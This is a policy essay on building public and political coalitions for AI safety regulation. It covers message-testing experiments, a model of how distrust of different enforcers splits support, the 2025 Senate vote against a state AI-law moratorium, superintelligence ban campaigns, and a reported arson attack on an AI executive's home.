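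| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention (percentage points) | Change in share willing to sign any petition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3 |

The pessimistic statement, which was mainly about jobs, changed what people wanted from politicians but not their willingness to act. This weakens the claim that jobs are the best theme for mobilising the public. Intentions were also a poor guide to behaviour. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

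The statements' effects did not differ significantly by ideology, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. This is consistent with Kahan's model, because the politician had no party, so readers had little idea whose side the message served.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on demand for intervention. With perhaps 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a comparison was about 5 points. The full 6.7-point effect had probably gone, but the survey could have missed a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points. Battiston and colleagues suggest that messages that mainly remind people of an issue lose their effect faster than those that teach them something. The United States had also held an election between the two surveys. A campaign can repeat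 its message, and even a brief effect matters just before a vote, but a new regulator needs support for years, which a single persuasive statement does not seem to provide.

### Whether everyday harms lead to the right rules

Campaigners who talk only about jobs and children may win rules that do little to prevent loss of control over AI. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their strategy could get no further than age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. They hope that public anger over cases such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide will lead to mandatory testing, independent audits and liability, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, though they do not claim that the extension will happen by itself.

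Some of these rules would apply to loss of control better than others. An agency that can demand documents from a company about a chatbot's effects on teenagers could also demand them about a model's escape. But a test for harmful advice wouldn't show much about whether a model would resist being switched off, and a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale wouldn't cover a dangerous system that a company uses internally. Legislators decide these details, and they have little reason to cover loss of control if nobody has asked them to.

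Messages may also not need to leave out catastrophic risk. In its first round, Engagious found that people supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Toscano and Stone found that 69% of voters thought AI companies should face major fines or penalties if an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, almost the same as the 70% who thought so if one persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Extinction may do badly in message tests partly because it is abstract, while a runaway system that cuts off the electricity is easy to picture and has an obvious culprit. It is unclear whether picturing it would move people to act, because the survey only asked about penalties.

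## Coalitions for AI safety regulation among groups that distrust different institutions

Groups that distrust different institutions can support the same AI rule for different reasons. On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, demanded more human control over AI at the same event in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that both attacked the power of the technology industry. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home.

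### How opposed reasons can support one measure

The earlier formula for a rule's expected benefit left out the harm that its enforcer might do. With that harm subtracted, a person has reason to back a measure if the result is above zero:

net benefit = perceived danger × share of the danger removed − harm expected from the enforcer

Suppose a union organiser distrusts AI companies and a pastor distrusts the federal government. Both put the danger from superintelligence at 0.30. Both read a petition for a ban that doesn't name an enforcer. Each imagines a competent and harmless enforcer who would halve the danger, so each sees a benefit of 0.15 and signs.

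Then a bill gives the job to a new federal department. The organiser expects it to work about as well as she had imagined and to do little harm (0.02), so she still sees a benefit of 0.13. The pastor thinks it would remove only a fifth of the danger, and he puts the harm from its powers at 0.10:

0.30 × 0.20 − 0.10 = −0.04

He now opposes the ban, although he fears superintelligence as much as he did when he signed. They agreed on the ban only while each could imagine a different enforcer.

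### Five measures and three kinds of distrust

The table applies this reasoning to five measures. It is illustrative and does not come from a survey. It assumes that all three groups fear AI, and that each distrusts one institution and relies on the other two. "Federal government" means the civilian agencies.

| Measure | Group that distrusts AI companies | Group that distrusts the federal government | Group that distrusts the military | Result |
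|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing with published results | Supports | Supports if the testers are not officials | Supports if testers see military systems too | Keeps all three |
| Liability for harm | Supports | Supports, because victims can sue without an agency | Accepts, though suing an army is hard | Keeps all three |
| Licences from a federal agency | Supports | Opposes | Supports if the military needs licences too | Loses one |
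| Ban on superintelligence | Supports | Supports until a bill names a federal enforcer | Supports if it binds the military | Keeps all three as a principle, loses one as a bill |
| Limits on military use | Accepts, but sees little need | Opposes, because officials would restrain an army it trusts | Supports | Loses one |

The group that distrusts the federal government leaves the coalition over licences, bans and military limits alike, because all three need a federal enforcer. A small change to a bill could also drive away the group that distrusts the military. For example, exempting defence work from a ban would let companies keep building the forbidden systems for the Pentagon.

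Testing and liability keep the coalition together partly because they give nobody the power to stop a dangerous system. A company can ignore a tester's published warning, and a court usually awards damages after the harm. The measures that are easiest to agree on may therefore be too weak for people whose main fear is loss of control.

Real groups don't match those in the table exactly. A libertarian may distrust the army as much as any other part of the state, and would then support limits on it. The table describes Republicans better, because they tend to trust the military.

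### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's first version instead required states to pause their AI rules to get additional federal broadband money. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. On 1 July, senators voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

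Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws gave different reasons. Democratic Senator Ed Markey said that Congress would not sell out children and local communities to enrich "Big Tech billionaires", according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). His fellow Democrat Maria Cantwell defended state consumer protection laws, such as those against robocalls and deepfakes, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Republican critics objected that the measure would endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Distrust of companies and distrust of Washington were both reasons to oppose the moratorium, because it would have used federal power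 to free companies from state rules.

The moratorium failed despite powerful backing. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

The Senate was less united than its nearly unanimous vote to remove the moratorium suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, had earlier agreed to a five-year version that exempted some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the all-night voting session. Only Thom Tillis voted against removal. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the negotiations for the moratorium, voted to remove it. Many senators probably did so because they expected the moratorium to fail anyway.

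The coalition also had an easier task than one seeking a new law, because it only had to block a measure, and each state could then keep whatever rules and enforcers it liked. The vote is good evidence that people with opposed reasons can defeat a measure together, but weak evidence that they could design a regulator. The victory was also not final, since the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee promised to keep trying.

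### From a statement to a set of principles

In a statement of 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, lists computer scientists, economists, artists, evangelical leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signers. The institute's newsletter reports almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

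Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* quotes the concerns behind the statement's call for a ban, which range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction. People could sign if they shared only one of these concerns. The statement also left open who would enforce the ban, so it attracted signers from left and right in the way the fourth row of the table suggests, though it has not led to a ban.

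The institute then tried to turn this agreement into a programme by gathering a coalition in New Orleans in January 2026 to approve 33 principles, which it published in March. The supporters listed in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen, Bannon, Rice and the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader.

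Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, so they can still reject some of them. One principle calls for independent oversight with real authority to prohibit AI systems, but none names a body to exercise that authority. Another requires democratic support for major changes to work and society, not "unilateral corporate or government decree". That wording suits both people who distrust companies and people who distrust the government, but a regulator would have to issue some government decrees.

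The institute's polling found that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. As in other polls, respondents could agree without accepting a particular regulator.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, unveiled the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026, eight days after the event with Bannon. The bill, which names an enforcer, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to exist.

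Some likely allies, such as the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse the ban. The group praised the two legislators, but its head, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies did support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

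This fits the prediction that a ban loses supporters once a bill names a federal enforcer, but Steinhauser did not say that the new department was the problem, and the prison terms or the pause could equally have deterred supporters. The bill also defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Critics can argue that this definition covers products already on sale, whereas many signers of the 2025 statement probably had a more distant technology in mind.

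A survey experiment could isolate how the choice of enforcer affects support for a ban. Researchers would describe the same ban to every respondent but randomly vary whether the description names a federal department, the states, private auditors or no one as the enforcer. If the table is right, support among people who distrust the federal government should fall sharply only when the description names the federal department.

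### When company heads ask for limits

Companies can also join a coalition that began with distrust of them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of several competitors backed him. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Patriot Post, also includes the charge that the companies wanted an exemption from antitrust law so they could form a cartel.

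Amodei later proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next one. Sacks called this plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

Sacks's first reply overlooks that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not, and that competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. A law that binds all of them would solve both problems, but it would also protect the companies that are already ahead, so a sincere request for such a law looks much like a selfish one. A compulsory wait would most hold back the companies with the most advanced models, so a request for one is some evidence against regulatory capture. A request for audits and assessments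 is some evidence of capture, because these cost a small company more in proportion to its income.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies. Liability can therefore appeal even to a prominent opponent of licensing. But accepting it on his terms is risky for a coalition, because he offers liability as a substitute for approvals, while many safety campaigners would see it as an addition.

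Support from company heads may also drive other coalition members away. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes today's AI leaders as an increasingly serious political liability in Washington. A politician who has promised to stand up to the industry will not want to introduce a bill that its richest members have praised.

### Four strategies for safety campaigners

Safety campaigners disagree about which allies to look for. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a mass movement that includes people worried about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Its best argument is that the AI industry has more political power than safety campaigners do. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, while a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026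 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that organised groups of voters will shape the result.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that such a movement would drop the risk of extinction for more popular causes, such as a halt to data centres. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. Supporters reply that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so the movement could hardly push it lower. That answers only part of the objection, because the movement could still use up the experts' credibility on demands unrelated to extinction.

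Other campaigners want to reach national conservatives and religious groups. At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, a psychology professor argued that superintelligence would ruin work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived it. Republicans then controlled the White House and Congress, which made these groups influential potential allies, but most safety campaigners leaned left and hardly anyone had approached them. Evangelical leaders' support for the New Orleans principles suggests that some of these potential allies were willing to listen.

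The main risk is that a speech written for one group will offend another. The professor compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and urged the audience to treat the developers of superintelligence as traitors. A progressive who heard this might leave the coalition, and an engineer considering speaking out against an employer might stay silent. The professor could have described the same threat to jobs without the comparison to immigrants, though the speech might then have excited the conference less.

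Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that campaigners worry too much about seeming respectable. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, he argues that most politicians have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI and that, once someone tells them, persuading them is the easiest step. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* therefore asks people to design policies against superintelligence and then inform everyone involved in making laws. The best argument for this approach is its results in Britain. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that by May 2026, 125 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed a statement calling for binding regulation. About three staff members did most of the work, and roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters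 signed. The assessment was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, and it discloses this conflict of interest.

Critics doubt that a signature means much. When Alfour reported 112 signers, a reader counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among them, looked up five, and found that only one had spoken publicly about the dangers of superintelligence. In March 2026, 11 members of the Commons from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Around 46 members of the Commons had signed ControlAI's statement by May, so at most about a quarter of them also sponsored a measure that said who would enforce it. This suggests that signing a statement takes much less commitment than sponsoring an amendment. It doesn't show that the other signers oppose the amendment, since few politicians sponsor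 any given one.

A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, which sets out ControlAI's plan for a ban, objected that the group relies on "mistake theory", the assumption that politicians fail to act because they do not know about a danger. Briefings help less if politicians know about the danger and have interests on the other side. ControlAI has so far succeeded with individual legislators, many of whom have little power, and not with the ministers whom AI companies lobby.

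A message that works in a private briefing may also fail with the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic Foundation surveys in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners talked more about existential risk. Many other things changed over those years, so the fall doesn't show that the campaigners' warnings backfired. It also fits poorly with the widespread concern about human survival in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, so changes in wording or samples may explain part of it.

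The last strategy is to work with the companies. According to Transformer, much of the safety community for years preferred private meetings with researchers, executives and policymakers to public campaigns. The companies understand their systems best, and a law they accept is more likely to pass and work. But people whose jobs and funding depend on AI companies may go easy on them without noticing. Alfour complains that the community favours projects that do not alienate its friends in the industry. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has compared the situation to three big oil companies whose founders all cared deeply about climate change.

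Employees of AI companies may be better partners than their bosses for a coalition of distrustful people. The engineers who backed the Sanders and Casar bill supported a ban on something their own employers might build, so their support is hard to explain as regulatory capture. But they cannot commit their companies to anything, and nobody seems to have tested whether the public finds them more believable than their bosses.

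### Distrust of the coalition's own experts and funders

People who join a campaign because they distrust powerful insiders may come to see its leaders as insiders too. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, provided much of the early money and talent for AI safety research. According to Transformer, a former Biden official said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as just to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington regards them as "the devil". The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

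Academics have also had doubts. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher Naomi Saphra compares these doubts to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 political and community leaders met in secret in New Orleans. The secrecy gave critics another argument. It may have been necessary, since a union leader and Steve Bannon would both have had to explain the meeting to their followers before it had achieved anything. But a movement against unaccountable power will have trouble defending closed meetings, and it would do well to publish the names of its funders and the minutes of later meetings.

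This kind of distrust is especially damaging to outside testing, the strongest measure in the table that keeps all three groups in the coalition. Many of the people with the skills to run the tests have worked at AI companies or taken money from effective altruists. If coalition members stop trusting these experts, they will have no more reason to believe the test results than a company's own assurances.

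### Why broad support may win few votes

A politician can lose more votes than they gain by backing a popular measure. Suppose 80% of voters support an AI rule and 20% oppose it, but only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 6% of the opponents, perhaps because they work in the industry. A politician who backs the rule gains votes from 0.8% of the electorate and loses votes from 1.2%.

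Coalitions of people with opposed politics find it especially hard to put electoral pressure on parties. A trade unionist and an evangelical Christian may want the same AI law, but if they vote for different parties because of wages or abortion, neither party has to fear losing them over AI. The few signatures on the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' experiment suggest that opinions about AI also rarely lead to action.

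The issue may be becoming more important. Cappelletti reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, hurried to publish AI proposals in September 2026, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight. Warren also backed a pause on advanced AI after the Washington event, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). All three are Democrats. If AI safety becomes mainly their party's cause, it may win more votes on the left but lose the conservatives who made the coalition unusual.

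### Anger that turns to violence

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written about existential risk from AI and had posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development.

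PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in the AI safety community also condemned the attack, while many social media users outside that community celebrated it. Transformer compares their reaction to the popularity of the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, a killing unrelated to AI. Campaigners who appeal to popular anger at rich executives may therefore attract some people who approve of violence against those executives.

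Transformer argues that a larger movement would make violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do. It points to climate activists, who have warned of catastrophe for decades without prompting many attacks on oil executives. The argument is reasonable, but one comparison cannot settle it. Even if a larger movement did make violence less likely, a single fatal attack could do the coalition lasting damage. Religious groups and unions might leave, and officials would have an excuse to treat campaigners as a security threat.

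A group can control what its own staff say, but a coalition with dozens of member organisations has no such control over most of the people who speak in its name. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that a reasonable public would shut them down.

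### A comparison with Britain's climate law

A coalition of British campaigners won a law against a large industrial risk. In May 2005, Friends of the Earth started the Big Ask, a campaign for the world's first binding national climate law. According to lgonza's assessment, around 200,000 people wrote to their members of parliament, and more than 100 organisations joined an alliance behind the campaign. It gathered signatures from 412 members of the House of Commons (64%). The government announced a bill after 18 months, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

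The Big Ask had a single demand, a law, so its supporters had to face the question of enforcement from the start. It also had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, and Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff. The campaign shows what a broad alliance can achieve. But its members mostly wanted the law for the same reason, so it doesn't show that an alliance of people motivated by distrust of different institutions would last as long.

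The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, is closer in that respect, though it had nothing to do with technology. A Labour donor chaired it, and the Conservative Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch in March 2011. It won the support of 87 members of parliament in about a year. Because it asked only for a referendum, people could join without agreeing on whether Britain should leave. It also helped that 61% of the public wanted a referendum before the campaign began.

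An AI campaign could make a similar demand, for example that no company may train a system above a certain size unless Congress votes to allow it. People who distrust companies and people who distrust federal agencies might both prefer this to letting an official grant licences. But legislators would still need experts to tell them which systems are dangerous, and an agency would have to check that nobody trains a system above the limit without permission.
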